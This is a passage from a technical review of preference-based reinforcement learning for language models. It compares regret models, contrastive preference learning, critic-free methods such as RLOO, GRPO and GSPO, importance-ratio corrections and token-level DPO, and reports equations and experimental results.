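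Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds, using synthetic raters who judged by regret. Some agents picked the action with the highest learned advantage, while others treated the learned advantages as rewards and maximised them. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better.

Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for the extra steps, greatly improved the agents that used the advantage as a reward but did not remove the bias completely. In another test, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward, as expected with a well-shaped reward.

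### A conversation as separate one-step problems

The 2023 paper applies the same reasoning to chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The reward models used to train them score one response at a time, and training maximises that score as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns, a choice the developers did not explain. The discount factor between tokens within a response is separate, and Ziegler and colleagues set it to 1.

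Comparisons of single responses cannot show which discount factor is right, because if each response counts as one action, its discounted return is $\gamma^0r=r$ for any $\gamma$. Such data therefore contain no evidence about how much raters care about later turns (assumption 3).

Knox and colleagues propose interpreting the score as an advantage. It would then already include a response's effect on the rest of the conversation, and maximising it one turn at a time would be correct. The algorithm stays the same, but raters have to foresee where each response will lead. The evidence that human preferences follow regret comes from a grid-based delivery task whose rules the subjects had learned, so it is an open question whether people who rate chat responses can foresee this.

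### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to train policies without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, the optimal advantage is

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives a prediction that contains only the policy:

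$$P(c^1\succ c^2)=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^1\mid s_t^1)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^2\mid s_t^2)\Bigr).$$

Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the raters' choices. The undetermined constant disappears because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they cannot all increase at once.

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip contains one action and both clips start in the same state. In contrastive preference learning, the value of each state corresponds to DPO's unknown term, $\log Z(x)$. Regret already subtracts this value, so the two clips can start in different states. The method therefore extends the idea behind DPO to comparisons like those Christiano and colleagues collected, but it assumes that the designers know the raters' discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be difficult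 to communicate.

The experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with clips of 64 steps and synthetic regret-based labels. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, the new method did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learned a reward. With the same kind of data, but with policies that learned from images instead of numerical states, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. The new method also trained about 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter of the parameters.

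Results with real human preferences were mixed. On one dataset for a hopping robot, contrastive preference learning scored 109, compared with 89 and 87 for two methods that learn a reward. On one dataset for a walking robot, it scored 48, compared with 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking data fit the regret model badly, because a single person had labelled them using fixed rules.

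### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the model instead of looking for a better-fitting one. They used the delivery grid again and tested whether raters' choices moved towards partial return or regret.

| Intervention | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the partial return or regret of each clip | Significant shift | Significant shift |
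| Teach raters to calculate it | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | Significant shift | No meaningful shift |
| Change only the question | Small but significant shift | Not significant |

The first intervention needs the true reward, so it is not practical when the aim is to learn that reward. It was tested with about 40 people per group, and the other interventions with nine or ten. Subjects trained on regret may have failed to transfer it to a new game because they were tired, as they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained raters already fitted the regret model better than trained raters fitted partial return.

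In the last intervention, one group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group said only which path it preferred. The instructions therefore partly determine what a preference measures, as they did for the raters who favoured an upright Ant robot.

A closer fit between raters' answers and the assumed preference model did not always produce a better policy. Raters who had learned to calculate partial return followed the partial-return model more closely, but rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial-return comparisons not fully determining the reward function, even when raters do exactly what the model assumes.

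## Treating a whole response as one action, 2023–2026

Control researchers use a critic, despite the extra memory and computation, because they expect gradients to be too noisy without one (assumption 5). These demands are high for text generation, where the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). PPO may have to keep four networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. From 2023 onwards, researchers argued that preference training could do without the critic, and often also that it should treat the whole response as one action. These are separate claims, and the evidence for the first is stronger.

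### One gradient, several estimators

REINFORCE can give the same gradient in both views because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for the whole response, including the KL penalty, and $b(x)$ is a baseline for the prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

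The right-hand side is a token-level policy gradient in which every token has the same advantage. The equality is exact, so a program that treats the response as one action still computes a probability for each token and adds up their logarithms.

Token-level algorithms usually credit a token only with the rewards that follow it, while treating the response as one action credits every token with the total reward. The expected gradient is the same in both cases. A token cannot affect earlier rewards, so their sum can be subtracted as a baseline.

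| Choice | Token-level view | Response-level view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A critic's prediction for each unfinished response | One number for the prompt |
| Reward credited to a token | Everything from that token on | The reward for the whole response |
| Importance ratio | One per token | One per response |
| Clipping | Cuts off single tokens | Cuts off whole responses |

Under either view, an algorithm may also divide the loss by the length of the response, which the equation above does not do. If the policy being updated has just produced the responses, every importance ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so only the first two rows of the table matter. Preference training in 2024 was close to this situation.

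### REINFORCE against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of PPO is necessary for preference training. They trained the language model Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and trained Llama-7B on HH.

Their first experiment varied λ, which sets how far PPO's advantage estimates rely on the critic. On HH with Llama, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient. Smaller values reduce noise but introduce bias, and in this experiment the bias hurt the reward more than the lower noise helped it.

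Clipping mattered little. It was active less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of model and dataset, and training went slightly better without it. Training took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the policy had little chance to move away from the one that had produced the data.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute both results to the pretrained starting point. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on a single next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. REINFORCE had a poor reputation for text generation because earlier researchers started from random or weak networks. If this explanation is right, assumption 5 depended on assumption 4, the near-random start.

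They then compared complete algorithms. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each one:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Bigr]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The other responses do not depend on $y_i$, so the baseline adds no bias. GPT-4 judged each model's output on 1,000 test prompts against the dataset's reference summary for TL;DR and against the response human raters had preferred for HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

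| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The 32.1-point gain, on Llama, came from three changes. Switching from PPO to a token-level policy gradient, which keeps the critic as a baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes clipping and the importance ratio, gained 20.3 points. Treating the response as one action, with a running average of rewards in place of the critic, gained another 3.0. Sampling four responses per prompt gained the remaining 8.8 but required more generation.

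Comparing the second and third rows gives the closest test of the two views. Win rates in the third row are higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, but with 1,000 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by one or two points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic is unnecessary here, but only weak evidence that treating a response as one action is better than treating it as many.

### Was PPO a fair opponent?

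On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient. GPT-4 was instructed to choose the more helpful response, and it is hard to be helpful in 16 tokens. PPO's win rate of 32.0 may therefore reflect one run that settled on very short answers more than it reflects the algorithm. The learning-rate search also covered only two values for PPO, compared with three for RLOO.

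Other studies from 2024 found well-tuned PPO stronger. In Ahmadian and colleagues' results, DPO beat PPO by almost 30 points on HH with Llama, whereas *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found PPO ahead of DPO. The conflict suggests that the PPO runs in the RLOO comparison were weak. But PPO's lead over DPO does not show that a critic is worth using, because PPO may still not beat RLOO. Neither set of results settles whether critics help with long chains of reasoning, for which some researchers have since returned to them.

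Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones or study over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. An algorithm that raises the score faster could also reach over-optimisation sooner.

### Deterministic transitions and the maze

Ahmadian and colleagues also argued from theory that text generation reduces to a bandit problem with one decision, because its transitions are deterministic.

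The reduction is valid, but it proves less than it seems to, because it also applies to other deterministic problems, such as a maze. Suppose a maze has 20 junctions in a row, each with one turn that leads onwards and one that leads to a dead end. A bandit learner that treats a full list of turns as one action, with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, has $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible actions, and only one succeeds. A learner that estimates the value of each turn at each junction has only 40 numbers to learn. Once it knows that the fifteenth junction is close to the exit, it can use this on any attempt that gets that far. Both learners have the same best policy, but the first doesn't use the information about individual junctions that makes the maze easy.

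In a deterministic environment, a plan made in advance can do as well as one that reacts to events. Intermediate states may still be useful for credit assignment. Determinism can even make them easier to evaluate, because the algorithm can return to exactly the same unfinished response and sample several continuations.

The better reasons for the response-level view are practical. A maze learner often returns to the same junction, but a language model rarely produces the same long prefix twice, so a critic has to generalise from other texts. A single score at the end of a response gives the critic little to learn from. A pretrained policy also often succeeds without guidance, unlike a maze learner starting from scratch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) left critics out of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to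 obtain reliable value models in a general way. These reasons depend on the task and the model, so they can hold for a 60-token dialogue reply but fail for a 30,000-token proof.

### ReMax, GRPO and other baselines without a critic

RLOO was one of several methods that replaced the critic with extra samples. ReMax, from 2023, generates one additional response to each prompt by always picking the most likely token, and subtracts its reward from that of the sampled response. ReMax relies on three properties of preference training that robotics tasks rarely combine. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists them as fast response generation, deterministic transitions, and a reward for the whole trajectory.

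*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the most likely response would earn 5.

| Method | Baseline | Advantages of the four responses |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 5 for every response | −3, −1, −1, 1 |
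| RLOO | Average of the other three | −2.67, 0, 0, 2.67 |
| Group mean only | 4 for every response | −2, 0, 0, 2 |
| GRPO | 4, then division by 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The group mean includes the response's own reward, even though a baseline is not supposed to depend on the action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this is harmless because the group-mean advantages are the RLOO advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, here three quarters. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that leaves out the standard deviation, is therefore equivalent to RLOO apart from this scaling.

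Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns, because it makes GRPO put extra weight on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 16 responses per prompt, the only correct answer in a group gets an advantage of 3.9, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

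Even a baseline for each prompt may be unnecessary. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled one response to each of 128 prompts and used the batch's average reward as the baseline. They compared this with sampling four responses to each of 32 prompts and using a separate average for each prompt. With everything else equal, the accuracies ended within half a point of each other on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems, as they did in nearly all the 2025 and 2026 evidence in the rest of this section, so this evidence may not carry over fully to learned reward models.

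### Why the samples stopped matching the policy

By 2025 the near-perfect match between the policy and its data had gone, for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues separate them by splitting each token's importance ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{software mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

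Here $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as the sampling software ran it, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy the training software computes from the same parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy.

Staleness grew as responses got longer. A batch takes as long to generate as its longest response, which may be tens of thousands of tokens. To use this time, developers split large batches into several updates, or let training continue while other responses were still being generated. In the second case, parts of the same response may come from different versions of the policy.

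The software mismatch exists even without any delay. One program generates text as fast as possible and another computes gradients, and the two round numbers differently and add them in different orders. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that their token probabilities differ little on average, but by as much as 1.0 for extreme tokens, which means one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

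The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetwork is chosen, and the difference spreads through the later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that such disagreements make very large ratios much more common. A few tokens can then dominate an exactly corrected gradient.

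Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems, deliberately running the sampler at lower numerical precision than the trainer. When they made one update per batch, so that no responses came from an older version of the model, the most stable method they tried was plain REINFORCE with a group baseline and a correction for the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed.

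*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends reducing the mismatch itself by running the trainer and the sampler in a more precise 16-bit number format. It points out that a corrected gradient still optimises the model as the trainer computes it, while users get the model as the sampler computes it.

### One ratio per response or one per token

Correcting exactly for sampling from a different policy requires the ratio of the whole response's probabilities under the two policies, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and this one response would outweigh the rest of the batch.

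Multiplying each token's gradient by its own ratio avoids the product. Han and Hu explain what is lost: the result is an unbiased gradient of a different objective, in which the current policy chooses each token but the old policy still decides which prefixes occur. Zheng and colleagues derive the same method as an approximation. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

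and the gradient of the right-hand side is the token-level one. The approximation gets worse quickly as the policies move apart, as the figures for 1,000 tokens show.

| Ratio of each token | Exact product | First-order approximation | Length-normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 1.0001 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 | 1.01 |

The last column is the ratio in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, introduced in 2025. It is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

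$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

GSPO computes one importance ratio per response, applies it to all the tokens and clips the whole response if the ratio leaves the allowed range. Lambert explains that if the reward belongs to the whole response, the correction should too. Because the ratio is averaged over the tokens, a single odd token also has little effect in a response of thousands. Qwen reported that GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model more efficiently than GRPO. GSPO also worked without Routing Replay, a technique GRPO needed to converge, in which the trainer reuses the subnetworks chosen under the earlier policy.

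The geometric mean solves the numerical problem but no longer gives the exact correction. In the last row of the table, the current policy is 21,000 times as likely as the old one to write the response, but GSPO raises the response's weight by only 1%. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes GSPO's ratio as biased, as it does the single-token ratio.

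One proposed method multiplies the token ratios only up to the current token. Later tokens don't affect whether the policy reaches a given prefix, so including their ratios only adds noise. When the two policies are close, the ratio for a full response of 1,000 tokens has about ten times the variance of the ratio for its first 100. The product's variance still grows along the response, so the method widens the clipping range with the square root of the token's position. On mathematics problems with a Python tool, it scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO at both model sizes tested.

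The proof that this ratio is unbiased assumes a correct advantage for each token. In practice, the algorithm gives every token the advantage of the whole response, which depends on later tokens chosen by the old policy. The algorithm is therefore less biased than GRPO in how it handles prefixes, but the later tokens still introduce bias.

### Correction or clipping?

GSPO's success may not come from using its ratio to reweight gradients. PPO and its successors use the ratio both for this and to decide when to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) kept GSPO's clipping but removed the reweighting, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Qwen had noticed that GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, and took this as a sign that token-level gradients are noisy. Discarding whole responses whose probability has changed too much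 could equally explain the benefit.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of reweighting and clipping in GRPO separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, and made two updates per batch. Removing the reweighting had almost no effect in GRPO, DAPO or GSPO. Removing the clipping made GRPO training unstable, but Dr. GRPO remained stable without it during the 300 steps of the test.

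With a single update per batch, the ratio stayed at 1, so clipping never took effect. GRPO improved for a while and then collapsed. This contradicts the idea that fresh samples make limits on updates unnecessary, which both Ahmadian and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues seemed to support. GRPO may have collapsed because a ratio fixed at 1 also leaves the software mismatch uncorrected, which Zheng and colleagues had seen cause collapse, but the Countdown experiments did not test this.

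Zhang, Kim and colleagues stabilised training by ignoring responses to which the policy already assigned a high probability, averaging above about 0.86 per token. A small change to a probability near 1 implies a large change in the distribution, measured by KL divergence. Their method does not require probabilities from the old policy and cut training time by about 18%.

When Zheng and colleagues made two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless they used both clipping and Routing Replay. The critic has remained optional in this line of work, but tightly limited updates, the other half of assumption 5, became necessary again once developers reused their samples.

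### Dividing by length

GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. The gradient identity sums over tokens, and dividing that sum by the response length $T$ changes what the policy learns.

Suppose two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each have an advantage of −1. Dividing by response length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so the long answer is penalized less per token. Among correct answers, shorter ones are rewarded more per token. Dr. GRPO drops the division because it can teach a model to write longer wrong answers. DAPO averages over all the tokens of all responses together. Within a batch, both variants give tokens with equal advantage the same weight.

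Zheng and colleagues tested the division on their 30-billion-parameter model. Training stayed stable, but the model performed worse than with the plain sum. They explain this using their approximation, under which the gradient of the divided objective is no longer proportional to that of the expected reward. *HISPO* (2026) writes out GSPO's gradient, which contains the same factor of $1/T$, so this objection applies to GSPO too. Zheng had also led the work on GSPO five months earlier, but the later paper does not compare the two methods directly.

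Hu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. For example, a correct answer might have 100 tokens and a wrong one 300, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a shared baseline of 0.5. If every token counts equally, the correct answer has a total weight of 0.5 × 100/400 = 0.125 and the wrong one −0.375, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. Counting each response equally instead gives weights of 0.25 and −0.25. When Hu and colleagues switched a run to equal weight per token, responses grew longer, and within 150 updates 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

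The two results are more compatible than they seem. Zheng and colleagues compared 16 responses to the same prompt, which tend to have similar lengths, so positive and negative weights roughly balance without any division. Hu and colleagues used one response per prompt and a baseline for the whole batch, which can mix short solutions to easy problems with long failed attempts at hard ones, so the weights may not balance. The plain sum is still correct in expectation, as the identity shows, because the imbalance averages out over many samples. But a single batch contains only a few hundred responses, so the imbalance can push an update in the wrong direction, which changes the lengths of the next responses.

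### Token ratios with a check on the whole response

The newest work mostly keeps the token ratio and tries to control its faults. Yu and colleagues studied the usual practice of capping all ratios at one fixed value. They measured the mismatch between sampler and trainer in odds, $p/(1-p)$, and found that its size hardly depends on how confident the model is. But the same mismatch in odds changes the ratio more when the model is less confident. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the sampler's, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, and 1.01 when it gives 0.99. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens. They tighten the cap as confidence rises, which gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

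Han and Hu point out that when ratios are capped, the gradient terms that a baseline multiplies no longer average to zero. Adding the same constant to every reward can then change the update. Subtracting the group mean solves this problem for response-level ratios, but it generally leaves some bias for token-level ratios unless the algorithm also subtracts the average gradient direction at each token.

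Hu and colleagues combine the two views. Each token keeps its own ratio, and all the tokens share the response's advantage. They measure how far the current policy's probability for each sampled token has moved since generation, and discard the whole response if the average is too high. They judge whole responses because the error of token-level correction comes from the prefixes. Ignoring only a token that has drifted too far leaves all the later tokens in a context that the current policy might never have produced. For a given average drift per token, their bound on the error grows with the square of the response's length.

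A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on samples about four updates old, with a test to select whole responses to ignore, improved through 6,000 updates, from 21.7% to 33.7% on two years of AIME problems. Ignoring single tokens instead led to a collapse near update 1,200. Without any test, accuracy stopped rising after about 4,000 updates. A 30-billion-parameter model did about equally well with and without the test at update 1,000, which may have been too early to see a difference. The Countdown experiments that found the reweighting unnecessary ran for 300 steps.

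## Token-level theory and denser rewards, 2024–2026

Methods such as RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, so a wrong number in a good summary becomes more likely along with the rest of the summary. From 2024, several groups argued that comparisons of whole responses can yield a score for each token, which would be a reason to keep the token-level view.

### Deriving DPO token by token

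The original derivation of DPO treats a response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues arrived at the same loss from the token-level view. Let $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ be the return that the best policy can expect once it has chosen token $a_t$, and $V^*(s_t)$ the value of the text before that choice. They split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a term $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that counts towards the token's reward. The two quantities then satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

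$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the Q-value of its best action. The soft version replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, because the best policy under a KL penalty keeps some randomness:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

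A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. The logits scaled by β can therefore serve as Q-values, and every language model is the best policy for some token reward. That reward may be useless, so training has to find the model whose implied reward fits the raters' choices.

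Combining the equations gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

In the sum over a response, the value of each unfinished text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the end token is zero, so only the prompt's value remains:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

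Two responses to the same prompt share the term $V^*(x)$, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the original derivation. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the DPO loss.

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) derived the same identity and showed where it needs deterministic transitions. If the next state were random, its value would differ from the value expected beforehand, and these differences would stay in the sum. Token-level DPO thus works because assumption 2, that the environment's dynamics are unknown and possibly random, does not hold for text generation.

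The earlier example, with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, shows what the log-ratios look like. Suppose A is a single token, while B and C have two tokens each and share the first. The reward arrives only at the end of a response, but the log-ratios of the best policy spread it across the response's tokens.

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Sum plus $V^*(x)=1.027$ |
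|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.027 | none | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.496 | −0.523 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.973 | 2 |

B's first token has a positive value because the model can still produce C after it. B's second token has a negative value because C was the better continuation.

### Why the token rewards are not unique

Potential-based shaping changes a reward by adding the difference in some function Φ between the new state and the old one:

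$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that potential-based reward shaping, which assigns each state a score and rewards changes in that score, leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a robot that gains reward by approaching a door loses the same amount on its way back, so walking in circles earns no extra reward.

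Over a complete response, the additions cancel except at the two ends. If Φ is zero at the end, the total changes only by $\Phi(x)$, which is the same for both responses in a comparison, so $r$ and $r'$ predict the same preferences. In the example, a reward given entirely at the last token and the log-ratios in the table are two such rewards, with $\Phi=V^*$, so a high log-ratio does not mean that raters liked that token.

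In text generation, two sets of token rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by a shaping term based on some potential Φ, because each unfinished response can be reached by only one sequence of tokens. Among these equivalent rewards, the one DPO learns is always the optimal advantage. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can still represent the best policy for any token reward, as long as the compared responses are complete and share a prompt.

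### A wrong salary and a wider search

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries to test whether its log-ratios locate mistakes. In one post, someone had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong salary and the wrong position. Two more summaries, one with an invented knee injury and one with a misplaced iPhone, gave similar results.

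Raters had judged only whole summaries, so the network could not have learned where such an error was from any single comparison and must have generalised from many. Three examples show that this can happen, but the researchers did not measure how often it does and called for a larger study.

The researchers also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable unfinished texts at each step instead of one. According to the derivation, searching for the most probable text under the best policy is equivalent to searching for the text with the highest penalised reward. On 256 test prompts judged by GPT-4, using five beams improved the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer, which the researchers interpreted as over-optimisation of the reward. The gain fits the theory but is weak evidence for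 it, since beam search also helps translation models never trained on preferences.

The derivation also explains why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so both can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Averaged over the reference model's own choices, the log-ratio cannot be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0.$$

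The average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, taken over the reference model's own responses, starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses are typical of the reference model's output and lose probability on average. Some of that probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

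### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues used the log-ratios as rewards for PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), has three parts:

1. Train a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO.
2. Run PPO with a reward of $\beta_1\log(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at every token, minus the usual KL penalty.
3. Add a small reward model's score at the last token, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

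They support the method with a proof about a learner that searches for the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. A response's score is its log-probability under a strong language model, and each token's reward is that token's log-probability. A learner that sees only the scores has to try all $A^H$ responses. If it also sees the token rewards, and some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, it needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,H\}}$ trials. Once an opening's probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can raise it, so the learner can rule out every response that starts that way. With $A=10$, $H=20$ and $\xi=2$, the learner needs $10^{20}$ trials without token rewards and at most 1,000 with them.

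The proof assumes that the learner observes the true reward of every token. Raters do not provide these rewards, so RTO has to estimate them from the same kind of comparisons that train an ordinary reward model. The result therefore shows that better labels help, but does not show that RTO makes better use of the same labels. The figure of $A^H$ also depends on the assumption that the learner cannot generalise from one response to another, although neural networks can. A second theorem starts from comparisons of complete responses, but it requires a reward that is linear in known features and does not compare RTO with response-level methods.

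The experiments are better evidence. They used Llama-3-8B, the UltraFeedback preference dataset and two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The scores below are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score at the last token (standard PPO) | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO's rewards, all paid at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
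| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, paid at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Same, with the DPO part deducted again at the last token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

Spreading the same total reward across the tokens instead of giving it all at the end raised the scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points. In the last version, the deduction cancels the DPO rewards, so each response's total is just the reward model's score. This version did about as well as full RTO, which suggests that the timing of the reward mattered more than judging quality better. RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval performance with about an eighth of the data. The benchmark comparison did not include RLOO, so it does not show that token rewards beat the simpler response-level methods.

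### What a denser reward can change

Shaping has a simple effect on an algorithm that uses observed returns. If Φ is zero at the end of the response, the return from token $t$ onwards becomes

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}r'(s_k,a_k)=G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

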